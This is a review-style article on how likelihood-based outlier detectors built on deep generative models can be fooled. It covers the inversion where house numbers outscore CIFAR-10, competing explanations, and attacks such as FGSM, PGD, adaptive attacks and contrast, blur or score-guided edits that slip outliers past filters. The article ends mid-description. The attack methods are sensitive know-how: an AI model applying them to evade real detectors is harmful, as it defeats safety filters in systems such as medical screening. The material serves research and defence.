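# Hiding outliers from deep generative models: attacks on likelihood-based detection and the defences against them

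## Using likelihood to detect outliers

Outlier detection, also called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, is the task of deciding whether an input comes from the distribution a machine learning model was trained on. Inputs from that distribution are called inliers, and all others are called outliers. Detection is needed because a neural network produces an output for any input. For example, a classifier trained to tell cats from trucks will label a photograph of a house number as one of the two, often with high confidence.

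In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed putting a filter in front of the classifier to reject outliers. A generative model learns the distribution of the training inputs and gives each new input a likelihood, which is the value of the learned probability density at that point. The filter rejects inputs whose likelihood is low. It is reasonable to expect this to work because a density has to integrate to one over all possible inputs, so training that raises it on photographs of animals must lower it somewhere else. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still describes likelihood scoring as a central approach to detection without labelled outliers, and *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) includes it among the methods it benchmarks on recordings of brain activity.

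Training a generative model to assign high likelihood to its training data does not guarantee that it will assign low likelihood to outliers. The likelihood of an image depends heavily on low-level properties such as contrast and smoothness, which anyone who controls the input can change.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A likelihood detector computes log p(x) for an input x and rejects x if the result is below a threshold τ. Rejecting an inlier is a false positive, and accepting an outlier is a miss. Raising τ produces more false positives and fewer misses.

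Operators usually set the threshold τ using held-out inliers, as *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) describes. They choose a tolerable false positive rate, say 5 per cent, and set τ so that 5 per cent of the inliers fall below it. This requires only inliers, as *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) points out, but balancing false positives against missed outliers would require examples of outliers, which operators generally lack. A detector can therefore have a false positive rate of exactly 5 per cent and still miss every outlier.

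To compare detectors without fixing τ, researchers sweep it over all values and plot the share of outliers caught against the share of inliers wrongly rejected. The area under that curve, the AUROC, equals the chance that a random outlier looks more anomalous than a random inlier. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower value means the detector tends to rank inliers as more anomalous than outliers. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, give an example where likelihood works well. They trained a generative model only on normal credit card transactions, tested it on 492 normal and 492 fraudulent ones, and got an AUROC of 0.946.

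Log-likelihoods of images have large magnitudes that grow with image size, so papers usually report the negative log-likelihood (NLL) in bits per dimension, which is the NLL in bits divided by the number of pixel values. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 pixel values. A lower NLL means the image is more probable under the model.

### How generative models yield a likelihood

A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network f that turns an image x into a vector z = f(x) of the same size. Training pushes z towards a simple distribution with a known density p(z), normally a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of the image itself:

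log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂f(x)/∂x|, with z = f(x)

The first term is high when z lies near the centre of the Gaussian. The second, the volume term, is high where f expands a small region around x, because the probability of the larger region in z-space is then packed into a smaller one in image space. Determinants of this size normally take a lot of computation. RealNVP and Glow, the flows used in many experiments on this subject, avoid this with coupling layers. Each coupling layer leaves part of its input unchanged, feeds that part to a neural network, and uses the output to scale and shift the rest. The layer's log-determinant is then the sum of the log scales, and the resulting likelihood is exact.

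Autoregressive models also give an exact likelihood, by a different route. They predict the pixel values one after another, each from those before it:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The log-likelihood is the sum of the logs of these factors, so an image gets a high likelihood if each pixel is easy to predict from the pixels before it. PixelCNN is the standard example for images.

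A variational autoencoder (VAE) assumes that each image arises from a short hidden code z, which a decoder network turns into a distribution over images, p(x | z). The likelihood of x is then an integral over all possible codes, which nobody can compute. An encoder network q(z | x) therefore proposes plausible codes for x, and the model reports a lower bound, set out along with the other families in a review chapter by Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), *Machine Learning*:

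log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The expectation, taken over codes from the encoder, measures how well the decoder reconstructs the image. The KL term penalises codes that stray from the prior p(z). A detector built on a VAE therefore thresholds a bound on the log-likelihood, which can be far from the true value. Choi and colleagues used the importance-weighted autoencoder, a variant that combines several sampled codes (16 in their case) for a better estimate.

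Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. Each model has an equivalent differential equation that carries an image continuously to Gaussian noise. This equation acts as a flow, so it gives the image a likelihood. Flow-matching models learn such an equation directly.

### The inversion

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether these likelihoods could identify data unlike the training set in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). They trained a Glow model on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension, while images from SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from street photographs, averaged 2.39. Fewer bits mean higher likelihood, so the model rated the house numbers as more probable than the kind of images it was trained on. The difference of about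 one bit per dimension amounts to some 3,300 bits per image over 3,072 dimensions. A second Glow, trained on the clothing thumbnails of FashionMNIST, showed the same pattern, averaging 2.96 for clothing and 1.83 for the handwritten digits of MNIST.

Histograms showed that the whole SVHN set was shifted towards high likelihood, so the effect was not caused by a few unusual images. PixelCNN and a VAE gave the same result on both pairs of datasets. Glow models trained on CelebA (photographs of celebrities) and on ImageNet also assigned higher likelihood to SVHN than to their own test data. However, a Glow model trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN.

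Choi and colleagues found the same thing at about the same time, measuring an AUROC of 0.075 for a single Glow model with CIFAR-10 as inliers and SVHN as outliers. The effect has persisted in models developed since 2018. In 2026, Bomatter and colleagues trained a flow-matching model on CIFAR-10 and measured an AUROC of 0.105 on the same pair.

| Model | Inliers | Outliers | AUROC of the likelihood | Source |
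|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.075 | Choi and colleagues |
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | uniform noise | 1.00 | Choi and colleagues |
| Importance-weighted VAE | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.423 | Choi and colleagues |
| Flow matching | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | Bomatter and colleagues |
| Flow matching | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | Bomatter and colleagues |
| Flow matching | CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | Bomatter and colleagues |

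The same Glow model that assigns house numbers a higher likelihood than photographs correctly assigns random noise the lowest likelihood (second row). A reversed rule, which rejects inputs with a high likelihood, would therefore accept the noise.

### When someone chooses the input

Nalisnick and colleagues said that they were studying ordinary datasets, which nobody had built to deceive a model, but they still urged caution about using deep generative models in unprotected user-facing systems. This caution is justified because an AUROC averages over outliers drawn at random, while an attacker chooses which outliers to submit. If a detector catches 98 per cent of outliers, the attacker can look for one in the other 2 per cent, or alter an outlier that the detector catches until it passes. Choi and colleagues described the same setting, in which prediction services are open to anonymous, untrusted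 users who each submit inputs from their own distribution.

A likelihood-raising attack changes an outlier so that it passes as an inlier, and the system behind the filter then processes an input it should never have received. A likelihood-lowering attack changes an inlier so that the filter rejects it, which blocks legitimate use or sets off false alarms. *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models* (Pope, Balaji and Feizi, 2019) gives medical imaging as an example of the potential harm. If a likelihood score is used to separate normal scans from abnormal ones, an attack on the score can produce a false diagnosis.

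Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, they have at most its output scores, perhaps for a limited number of queries. For detectors in particular, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) distinguishes three adversaries. The first does not know that a detector is in place, the second knows the detector and its parameters, and the third knows the type of detector and how it was trained but has no access to the trained detector. This third attacker trains a substitute on similar data, attacks it, and hopes that the result also works on the original. The inversion makes a simpler attack possible, since someone who knows only which sorts of image score well can produce one without any model.

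Then there is the question of what the attacker may change. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, order the possibilities by how tightly they bind:

- Under a bounded perturbation, the attacker receives an image and may alter it only slightly. Researchers usually express this as a budget ε. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets every pixel value move by up to 8 of its 255 steps; an L2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change.
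- A content-preserving edit may be as visible as the attacker likes, provided that the content survives. Gilmer and colleagues mention people who stream pay-per-view boxing matches illegally and crop the picture or film a television screen to get past automatic matching. The viewers do not mind.
- With a free choice of input there is no starting image to stay close to, although the attacker may still need the result to look unsuspicious or to carry some payload.

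Most experiments use bounded perturbations because they are easy to measure. Gilmer and colleagues object that real attackers seldom face such a constraint. The objection is strong for likelihood-raising attacks, since someone trying to get an outlier past a filter usually has no reason to keep it close to the original. The bound does serve one purpose here, which is to ensure that the altered input is still an outlier. Without it, an attack could turn a house number into a convincing dog, for which a high likelihood would be correct.

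### Raising or lowering a likelihood by gradient

The standard white-box attacks come from work on classifiers, where they increase the classification error. Pope and colleagues adapted them to flows by replacing this error with the log-likelihood.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. The attacker computes the gradient of log p(x) with respect to the pixels, which gives for each pixel value the direction that raises the likelihood, and moves every value by the full budget in that direction:

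x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ log p(x))

Replacing the plus sign with a minus gives the attack that lowers likelihood. If log p were linear near x, this step would be the best possible under an L-infinity budget of ε, changing log p by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. That sum has 3,072 terms for a CIFAR-10 image, so changes too small to notice in any one pixel can add up to a large change in the score.

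Real log-likelihoods curve, and one big step may overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small ones:

1. Start from the image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of log p at the current point.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign, or against it to lower the likelihood.
4. Project back: clip any value that has drifted more than ε from the original, and any that has left the valid range of pixel values.
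5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, or stop once the score has crossed the threshold.

For an L2 budget, the attacker scales the gradient to a fixed length instead of taking signs, and the projection shrinks the total change whenever it exceeds the budget. Stopping early can be useful because an image needs only the likelihood of an ordinary inlier to pass as one, and a far higher likelihood may itself look odd.

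### Adaptive attacks

If the defender replaces log p(x) with a better score, running the old attack against the new detector proves little, because that attack was designed against log p(x). *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that an adversary constructs after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and bound only by the agreed limits on access and on changes to the input. Against a likelihood detector, this means running PGD on the new score.

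Carlini and Wagner tested a network trained to recognise manipulated MNIST digits. It caught 98.5 per cent of attacks that weren't designed to evade it. When they designed attacks to evade the detector too, they succeeded every time, and the average L2 change to the image rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. They bypassed all ten detection methods in their survey.

By 2020 most papers proposing defences reported adaptive attacks, but these evaluations were not enough to establish robustness. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented all thirteen published defences it examined, nearly all of which had been evaluated this way. One was a classifier built on a VAE, with a detector that rejected inputs with unusual class probabilities. Standard PGD worked poorly against its combination of networks and random sampling. On CIFAR-10, however,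 the defence first passed each image through a fixed feature extractor. Tramèr and colleagues altered the image until its features matched those of a clean image from another class, and this attack succeeded every time.

Some defended scores are hard to attack with gradients only for technical reasons. The size of a compressed file, for instance, changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. The attacker can then use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which computes the real score on the forward pass and substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the score involves random sampling, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no automatic procedure can replace this kind of tailoring. A failed attack may therefore show only that the attacker did not try hard enough, whereas one successful attack shows that the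 defence fails under the stated limits.

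## Why simple and low-contrast images receive high likelihoods

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gives a flat grey image a higher likelihood than it gives the house numbers in SVHN. Nalisnick and colleagues measured 0.589 bits per dimension for an image with every pixel value at 128, compared with 2.39 for SVHN and 15.773 for random noise (lower values mean higher likelihood). Their FashionMNIST model had a similar range, from 0.339 for an all-black image to 8.686 for noise. Photographs fall between these extremes, and a few measurable properties account for much of an image's position.

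### Variance and contrast

Nalisnick and colleagues moved the pixel values of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images towards 128, which greys an image without changing what it shows. The likelihood of both datasets rose.

They explained this with a second-order approximation. Let p* be the training distribution and q some other distribution. The inversion occurs when the average of log p(x) is higher over q than over p*. They replaced log p by its second-order Taylor expansion around a point x₀ and assumed that both distributions have their mean at x₀. The linear terms then cancel, which leaves

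E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr{H (Σ_q − Σ_p*)}

Here Σ_q and Σ_p* are the covariance matrices of the two distributions, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at x₀. If log p curves downwards in every direction from x₀, the distribution with the smaller variance gets the higher average likelihood.

Working out H required a simpler model, CV-Glow. This is a version of Glow whose coupling layers shift pixel values but do not scale them, so the volume term is the same for every image. CV-Glow also gave SVHN higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10, so the inversion does not depend on a volume term that varies between images. The volume term had looked responsible because, in the ordinary Glow, SVHN had a slightly lower latent density than CIFAR-10 but a much higher volume term.

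For CV-Glow, and with covariances between pixels set to zero, the difference between SVHN and CIFAR-10 becomes

(12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / 2σ²

The three numbers are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's variance exceeds SVHN's in each colour channel, summed over the 1,024 pixel positions. The α's depend on the network's weights, and σ² is the variance of the latent Gaussian. Squares cannot be negative, so no setting of the weights reverses the sign. This agrees with two results from the ordinary Glow. SVHN scored higher throughout training, and averaging five separately trained models left the gap almost unchanged. Swapping the two datasets flips the sign, which fits the finding that a model trained on SVHN does not give CIFAR-10 higher likelihoods.

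Nalisnick and colleagues called the approximation crude. It is accurate only near x₀, and at some pixels the two datasets' means differ by as much as 38 on the 0–255 scale. *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2019) points out that stopping at the second order amounts to treating the model as a single Gaussian.

### A Gaussian over two pixels

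A Gaussian is still enough to reproduce the main biases, provided that neighbouring pixels are correlated. Take two adjacent pixels and measure the brightness of each from its mean, in standard deviations, so that both have variance 1. Let their correlation be 0.98. The variance along the sum, s = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, is then 1.98, and the variance along the difference, d = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, is 0.02. The log-density is

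log p(x₁, x₂) = constant − s²/(2 × 1.98) − d²/(2 × 0.02)

A deviation of length 0.2 along the sum, which brightens both pixels together, lowers the log-likelihood by 0.04/3.96, or 0.01 nats. (A nat is the unit of log-likelihood with natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits.) The same deviation along the difference, which makes one pixel brighter and the other darker, lowers the log-likelihood by 0.04/0.04, or 1 nat.

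Now treat an image with 3,072 pixel values as 1,536 independent pairs of this kind. Each squared term costs half a nat on average, so an average sample loses 1 nat per pair relative to the peak of the density. A flat grey image at the mean loses nothing. It beats the average sample by 1,536 nats, or 0.72 bits per dimension. Other changes to an average sample have the following effects:

| Change | Log-likelihood per pair, in nats | Log-likelihood in bits per dimension |
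|---|---|---|
| Set both pixels to the mean grey | +1.00 | +0.72 |
| Halve the contrast | +0.75 | +0.54 |
| Smooth: replace both pixels by their average | +0.50 | +0.36 |
| Add independent noise of standard deviation 0.1 | −0.25 | −0.18 |
| Add independent noise of standard deviation 0.2 | −1.01 | −0.73 |

Smoothing removes the difference between neighbours and leaves their sum unchanged. The difference is typically only about 0.14, yet removing it recovers half of the log-likelihood the sample loses. Noise has the opposite effect. It spreads evenly over the sum and the difference, but 99 per cent of the log-likelihood lost to it comes from the difference, where the model has very little variance. The noise can be faint. The variances that Nalisnick and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 imply a standard deviation of about 63 steps per pixel value, so noise of 0.1 is about 6 steps out of 255.

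The Gaussian in this example is the true distribution, so even a perfect model of these pixel pairs would give a flat image a higher likelihood than its own samples. It would almost never generate one, though, because the total loss of a sample averages 1,536 nats with a standard deviation of only 39.

### Compressibility

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, compared twelve datasets at once, all resized to 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels. Two of the sets were synthetic: images of one random colour, and images of uniform random noise. These are average scores from PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, after training on CIFAR-10:

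| Dataset | Content | NLL in bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | one random colour per image | 0.25 |
| Omniglot | handwritten characters | 0.43 |
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 0.55 |
| FashionMNIST | clothing | 0.83 |
| SVHN | house numbers | 1.19 |
| CIFAR-10 (test) | animals and vehicles | 2.21 |
| CelebA | faces | 2.42 |
| TrafficSign | road signs | 2.51 |
| Noise | random pixel values | 8.22 |

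The top and bottom rows show a limit of the variance explanation. Both synthetic sets draw their values uniformly from the full range, so their individual pixels have the same variance, which is larger than in CIFAR-10. An approximation that uses only this variance would therefore give both sets lower likelihoods than CIFAR-10, but they lie at opposite ends of the table. The sets differ in the correlation between neighbouring pixels, which the CV-Glow calculation sets to zero and the two-pixel Gaussian keeps.

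Serrà and colleagues averaged noise images over blocks of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels a side, then enlarged the results to the original size. The log-likelihood under Glow rose with each increase in block size. They attributed the rise to falling complexity, since only the block size had changed. However, averaging also lowers contrast, because the mean of four independent values has a quarter of their variance. The test therefore changes both complexity and contrast, so the random-colour images are better evidence that lack of detail matters by itself.

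To measure complexity, they losslessly compressed each image and divided the file size in bits by the number of pixel values. Across all twelve datasets, the correlation between this measure and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, depending on the model and the compressor (PNG, JPEG2000 or FLIF), and between −0.75 and −0.78 for models trained on FashionMNIST. Flat images and noise widen the range of complexity and probably make these correlations stronger.

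A model's negative log-likelihood (NLL) for an image should be closely related to the image's PNG file size. Any probability model can serve as a compressor that encodes an image x in −log₂ p(x) bits, which is the image's NLL. PNG and a model trained on CIFAR-10 both save bits by predicting a pixel from its neighbours, so they compress the same images well.

On SVHN, ranking images by PNG size alone gives an AUROC of 0.077, close to the 0.083 from Glow's likelihood. The two scores differ more on CelebA, where file size gives 0.414 and the likelihood gives 0.621, and on traffic signs, where they give 0.356 and 0.609. The likelihood therefore contains some information about the training set beyond complexity, but not enough to make a usable detector for these datasets.

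Diffusion models have the same bias, including on larger images. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, built a sampler that steers towards regions of high density. It produced blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, depending on the noise level at which steering began, although the training data contained no cartoons. The usual samplers never produced images with such high likelihoods. For a model of face photographs at 256 by 256 pixels, the correlation between the estimated likelihood and the amount of information in the image was 97 per cent.

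### Pixel intensity in variational autoencoders

The direction of a bias can depend on how a model turns its output into a probability. Chauhan, Mohan U and colleagues (2021), in *Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods*, trained a VAE on FashionMNIST and scored uniform images of every shade from black to white. The likelihood was high at both extremes and lowest for mid-grey, whereas making images greyer raises their likelihood under Glow.

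The cause lies in the decoder. For each pixel, this VAE's decoder outputs the parameter λ of a continuous Bernoulli distribution, a density over brightness x between 0 and 1:

p(x) = C(λ) λˣ (1 − λ)¹⁻ˣ

C(λ) is the constant that makes the density integrate to one. Reconstructing a dark pixel requires a small λ, which concentrates the density near 0, while a mid-grey pixel requires λ = ½, which spreads the density evenly over the whole range. The score of a perfect reconstruction therefore depends on brightness. It is about 2 nats for a pixel at 5 per cent brightness and 0 for one at 50 per cent. When Chauhan and colleagues plotted this score against brightness, the curve was nearly identical to the VAE's likelihood curve. MNIST digits are mostly black, so this effect raises their likelihoods for reasons unrelated to their shapes.

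A VAE with a categorical decoder, which assigns a separate probability to each of the 256 pixel values, also produced a U-shaped likelihood curve when trained on CelebA. This decoder should not favour any pixel value, because a perfect reconstruction puts probability 1 on the correct value, whatever it is. In practice, the decoder concentrated probability on the correct value near black and white but spread it over neighbouring values for greys.

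High-contrast images received higher likelihoods with the continuous Bernoulli decoder, and the top-scoring CelebA photographs were faces against dark backgrounds. The categorical decoder gave high-contrast images lower likelihoods because the VAE reconstructed them less accurately. Lowering an outlier's contrast raises its likelihood under the flows that researchers have tested, but under a VAE the effect depends on the decoder's output distribution, which an attacker without access to the model may not know.

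### Flows predict pixels from their neighbours

The experiments so far show which images score well, but not how a trained network comes to score them this way. Kirichenko and colleagues examined the coupling layers of RealNVP. Each layer replaces a hidden value x (one that its network does not receive as input) with (x + t) · exp(s), where t is the shift and s is the log scale. Training favours a large s because it raises the volume term. But a large s also magnifies whatever remains after the shift, which pushes the latent vector away from the centre of the Gaussian. A large s therefore raises the likelihood only where x + t is close to zero, that is, where −t accurately predicts x, so an image gets a high likelihood when the layers predict its hidden pixels well.

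In the usual checkerboard arrangement, each hidden pixel's neighbours are visible, so a layer can predict the pixel by copying their colour. This works for almost any picture. A RealNVP trained only on clothing also predicted the pixels of handwritten digits. The values of s were largest in plain backgrounds and large patches of one colour.

Kirichenko and colleagues then hid whole halves of the image, so that neighbouring pixels were of little use for prediction. The first layer predicted the hidden half badly, but later layers reconstructed it almost perfectly, even for digits. A network trained on clothing could not infer the top of a digit from its bottom, but the first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, where the next layer could use it. Kirichenko and colleagues call this co-adaptation and suspect that it also occurs with checkerboard masks.

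Two further results support this account. Narrowing the networks inside the coupling layers, which limits how much information they can pass on, made a model trained on clothing images better at detecting digits. And when a flow was trained explicitly to give one dataset high likelihood and another low likelihood, it did so. Flows can therefore separate the datasets, but ordinary training leads them to a solution that gives high likelihood to most structured images.

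### Simple images lie near the centre of the latent space

Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, object that the coupling layers cannot be the whole cause, because PixelCNN has none and shows the same inversion. They propose that a flow maps simpler images to denser parts of its latent space, whatever its architecture. Their hypothesis takes the form of an inequality:

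(ε²/L²) · (1 − P(B)) ≤ C₁ · exp(C(x))

C(x) is the compressed size of the image per pixel value, and C₁ is a constant. B is a ball of radius ε around the latent vector z, P(B) is the probability inside it, and L limits how strongly the flow stretches distances near x. As the image becomes simpler, the right side shrinks and the left side must shrink with it. The likelihood then rises either because P(B) grows, which puts z in a denser region, or because L grows, which allows a larger volume term.

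They derived the inequality from experimental observations and proved it analytically only for images whose pixels are independent Gaussians. In the experiments, they trained five flows (Glow, CV-Glow, iResNet, ResFlow and IDF) on CIFAR-10, then scored pooled noise, as well as CIFAR-10 images that they had simplified by pooling or made more complex by adding noise. Simpler images had a higher latent density in all ten combinations of flow and image set. They also had a higher volume term in the three flows where that term can vary.

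Osada and colleagues correct a detail of the earlier analysis by Nalisnick and colleagues, which they read as implicitly assuming that latent density and volume stay much the same across datasets. But both differ considerably between datasets, and they vary together.

The hypothesis also accounts for the latent position of SVHN. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, nearly all samples lie about √3072, or 55.4, from the origin. The flow places both CIFAR-10 test images and SVHN images at about this distance. Osada and colleagues suggest that it would place SVHN images further out because they are unfamiliar, but that their simplicity brings them closer, by coincidence to the same distance as CIFAR-10. They measured this effect of simplicity on altered images, but the distance at which SVHN would lie without it is conjecture.

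### High density with little probability

A model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates house numbers, even though it assigns them such a high density. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, explain this by distinguishing density from probability. The probability of a region is roughly its density times its volume, so a very dense region can still have almost no probability if it is thin enough.

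Their example is a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The inlier component is wide (standard deviation σ) in two directions and thin (ε) in the third. The outlier component is wide in one direction and thin in the other two, and has a small weight δ. Its peak density is higher than the inlier component's whenever ε is less than about σδ. With σ = 1, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, only one sample in a hundred is an outlier on average, but the outlier peak is about ten times as high as the inlier peak.

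The local intrinsic dimension at a point is the number of directions in which data can vary around it. Here it is 2 for the inliers and 1 for the outliers. Simple images have a lower dimension than detailed ones because fewer independent changes are possible without leaving the set. This account explains why outliers receive higher likelihoods than inliers only when the outliers are simpler than the training data. If they were more complex, a high density over them would add up to substantial probability, and the model would generate them.

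Kamkari and colleagues tested the idea by estimating the dimension from the trained model and rejecting images with a low likelihood or a low dimension. For models trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.063 to 0.936 for a flow and from 0.064 to 0.944 for a diffusion model. On CelebA the flow reached only 0.655, so low dimension explains the SVHN result much better than the CelebA result.

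### Agreement and conflict between the explanations

All these accounts link the inversion to local structure and detail rather than to what an image shows. Kamkari and colleagues describe their work as complementary to Kirichenko and colleagues'. The geometry explains how a well-fitted model can have thin regions of excessive density, and the dependence on neighbouring pixels explains why images of house numbers fall into one.

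The explanations differ on whether the model is wrong. In the Gaussian account, a perfect model would also give simple images the higher density. Kamkari and colleagues think it much more plausible that no image belongs to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The true CIFAR-10 density on SVHN's house numbers would then be zero, and a high score there would be an error, though one confined to so small a volume that it barely affects the fit. They do not blame poor fit in general, because the likelihood also fails to separate outliers from the model's own samples. In their experiments, generated images usually scored below both the training data and the outliers. The difference matters in practice because better training could in principle remove an error but not a property of the true distribution.

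Kamoi and Kobayashi instead attribute the problem to the standard Gaussian from which most models start. Datasets often form separate clusters, and a continuous mapping from a single Gaussian must leave regions of high density connecting them. For Glow trained on trousers and sneakers from FashionMNIST, replacing the single Gaussian with a mixture of two raised the NLL of MNIST digits from 1,372 to 2,680. But their own control weakens the argument. Single-Gaussian models trained on trousers alone, or on sneakers alone, still gave the digits a much lower NLL than the mixture model did, even though one class has no separate clusters to connect.

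*Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) reports that five kinds of model trained on CIFAR-10 rank images by density in the same order, from smooth to busy. The five include a diffusion model and I-JEPA, a network that predicts features of hidden image regions and does not generate images. The order persisted when Glow, PixelCNN++ and the autoregressive transformer iGPT were retrained on only the tenth of CIFAR-10 with the lowest density. Glow and iGPT produced a recognisable version of it after training on a single complex image. The cause therefore cannot be that most training images are simple, and it cannot be the variance between training images, since a single image has none. But even a complex image contains thousands of neighbouring pixels with similar values, so the result is still compatible with the account based on local prediction.

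## Hiding outliers with ordinary image edits

An attacker who knows that likelihood models favour smooth, low-contrast images can exploit this without access to the model, by using any photo editor to lower an image's contrast, blur it or paint over its background. If the detector returns its scores, the attacker can also search for the edit that works best.

### Edits that need no access to the model

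An edit often needs to raise an outlier's likelihood only slightly. Under the PixelCNN++ model that Serrà and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a typical CelebA face needs to gain only about 0.21 bits per dimension to score as well as a typical inlier, and a traffic sign about 0.30. In the two-pixel Gaussian described earlier, halving the contrast gains 0.54. Real images are more complicated, but likelihood also rose when Nalisnick and colleagues greyed photographs and house numbers.

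Lowering an image's contrast does little harm to its content. An 8-bit image at a tenth of its original contrast still has about 25 levels of brightness, so shapes remain visible and a recipient can stretch the contrast back. A classifier behind the filter may recognise a faded image less reliably, but this matters only if the attacker needs the classifier to respond in a particular way.

Blurring damages the image more, because it permanently removes fine detail such as small text. Karczewski and colleagues blurred 256×256-pixel test photographs of faces at six strengths and scored them with a diffusion model. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blur raised it further.

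Making an image's background plain leaves the object untouched. Omniglot, MNIST and FashionMNIST contain greyscale images with large, empty black areas, and Serrà and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.010 for them with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. These datasets also differ from CIFAR-10 in other ways, so the results do not isolate the effect of the background. Ben-Hamu and colleagues (2024), cited by Karczewski and colleagues, tested this more directly and found that inserting a grey patch into an image raised its likelihood under a flow-based model.

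Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, tested flows on standard collections of damaged photographs. Likelihood was very sensitive to added noise, but the flows assigned high likelihood to blurred and colour-shifted images. Glow's average AUROC was 0.577 over all 19 kinds of damage to CIFAR-10 images. It was 0.362 on ImageNet photographs of 64 by 64 pixels, where fewer of the 15 kinds of damage involve noise, so the damaged images tended to score as more normal than intact ones. Because both these photographs and the blurred faces were inliers before editing, the results show which way editing moves the score, but not whether it would get an outlier past a filter.

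### The best edit depends on the detector

Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (a different group from the Choi and colleagues of 2018), edited actual outliers. They trained a VAE on CIFAR-10 and varied the brightness of CelebA and SVHN images from 0.2 to 1.8 times the original, without searching for the most damaging value. One of their detectors was a likelihood ratio, which compares the likelihood from the main model with that from a second model trained on perturbed images. The perturbation could be random noise or blur, and this choice reversed the effect of brightness:

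| Outliers | Perturbation used to train the second model | AUROC at 0.2 × brightness | Original | 1.8 × brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | random noise | 0.010 | 0.333 | 0.870 |
| CelebA | Gaussian blur | 0.941 | 0.458 | 0.004 |
| SVHN | random noise | 0.004 | 0.050 | 0.457 |
| SVHN | Gaussian blur | 0.995 | 0.947 | 0.312 |

The last row is the most worrying for a defender because the detector handled ordinary house numbers well, yet a single fixed edit pushed it below chance. An attacker who does not know which version of the detector is running can submit one dark copy and one bright copy. Choi, Yoon and colleagues also proposed a score that estimates how much the model's parameters would change if the image were added to the training data. Its AUROC on CelebA stayed between 0.774 and 0.976 across the full range of brightness, though nobody in this experiment tried to defeat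 it.

### Searching with nothing but scores

*Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reports the most thorough black-box test of generative detectors. Several detectors had reached AUROCs above 0.99 with CIFAR-10 as inliers and SVHN as outliers, and Yoon and colleagues tested whether they would also catch variations missing from the SVHN test set. Their attacker sees only the detector's score f(x), which is higher for more anomalous inputs.

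The attacker chooses from a *variation model*, the set of all images that a generator g can produce from a short code z. Yoon and colleagues used three:

- **Affine** changes have five settings: rotation by up to 45 degrees either way, horizontal and vertical shifts of up to 10 pixels, scaling by 0.9 to 1.5, and shear of up to 30 degrees.
- **Colour** changes have four: brightness and contrast between 0.5 and 1.5 times the original, saturation between 0 and 2 times, and any shift of hue.
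- **StyleGAN2**, an image-generating network, produces new outliers from a code of 64 numbers. Yoon and colleagues trained one copy on SVHN and another on CelebA.

The affine and colour models start from an existing outlier and keep its content, so the result is still an outlier. Other attacks use a perturbation budget to ensure this.

The attacker wants the code z that minimises f(g(z)). This function has many local minima, and an ordinary descent method got stuck in them. Yoon and colleagues therefore defined a probability distribution that favours codes with low scores,

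p(z) ∝ exp(−f(g(z)) / T)

and sampled from it with a Markov chain. They rescaled each detector's scores to mean 0 and variance 1 on inliers, so that the same temperature T = 1 suited all of them. The chain works as follows:

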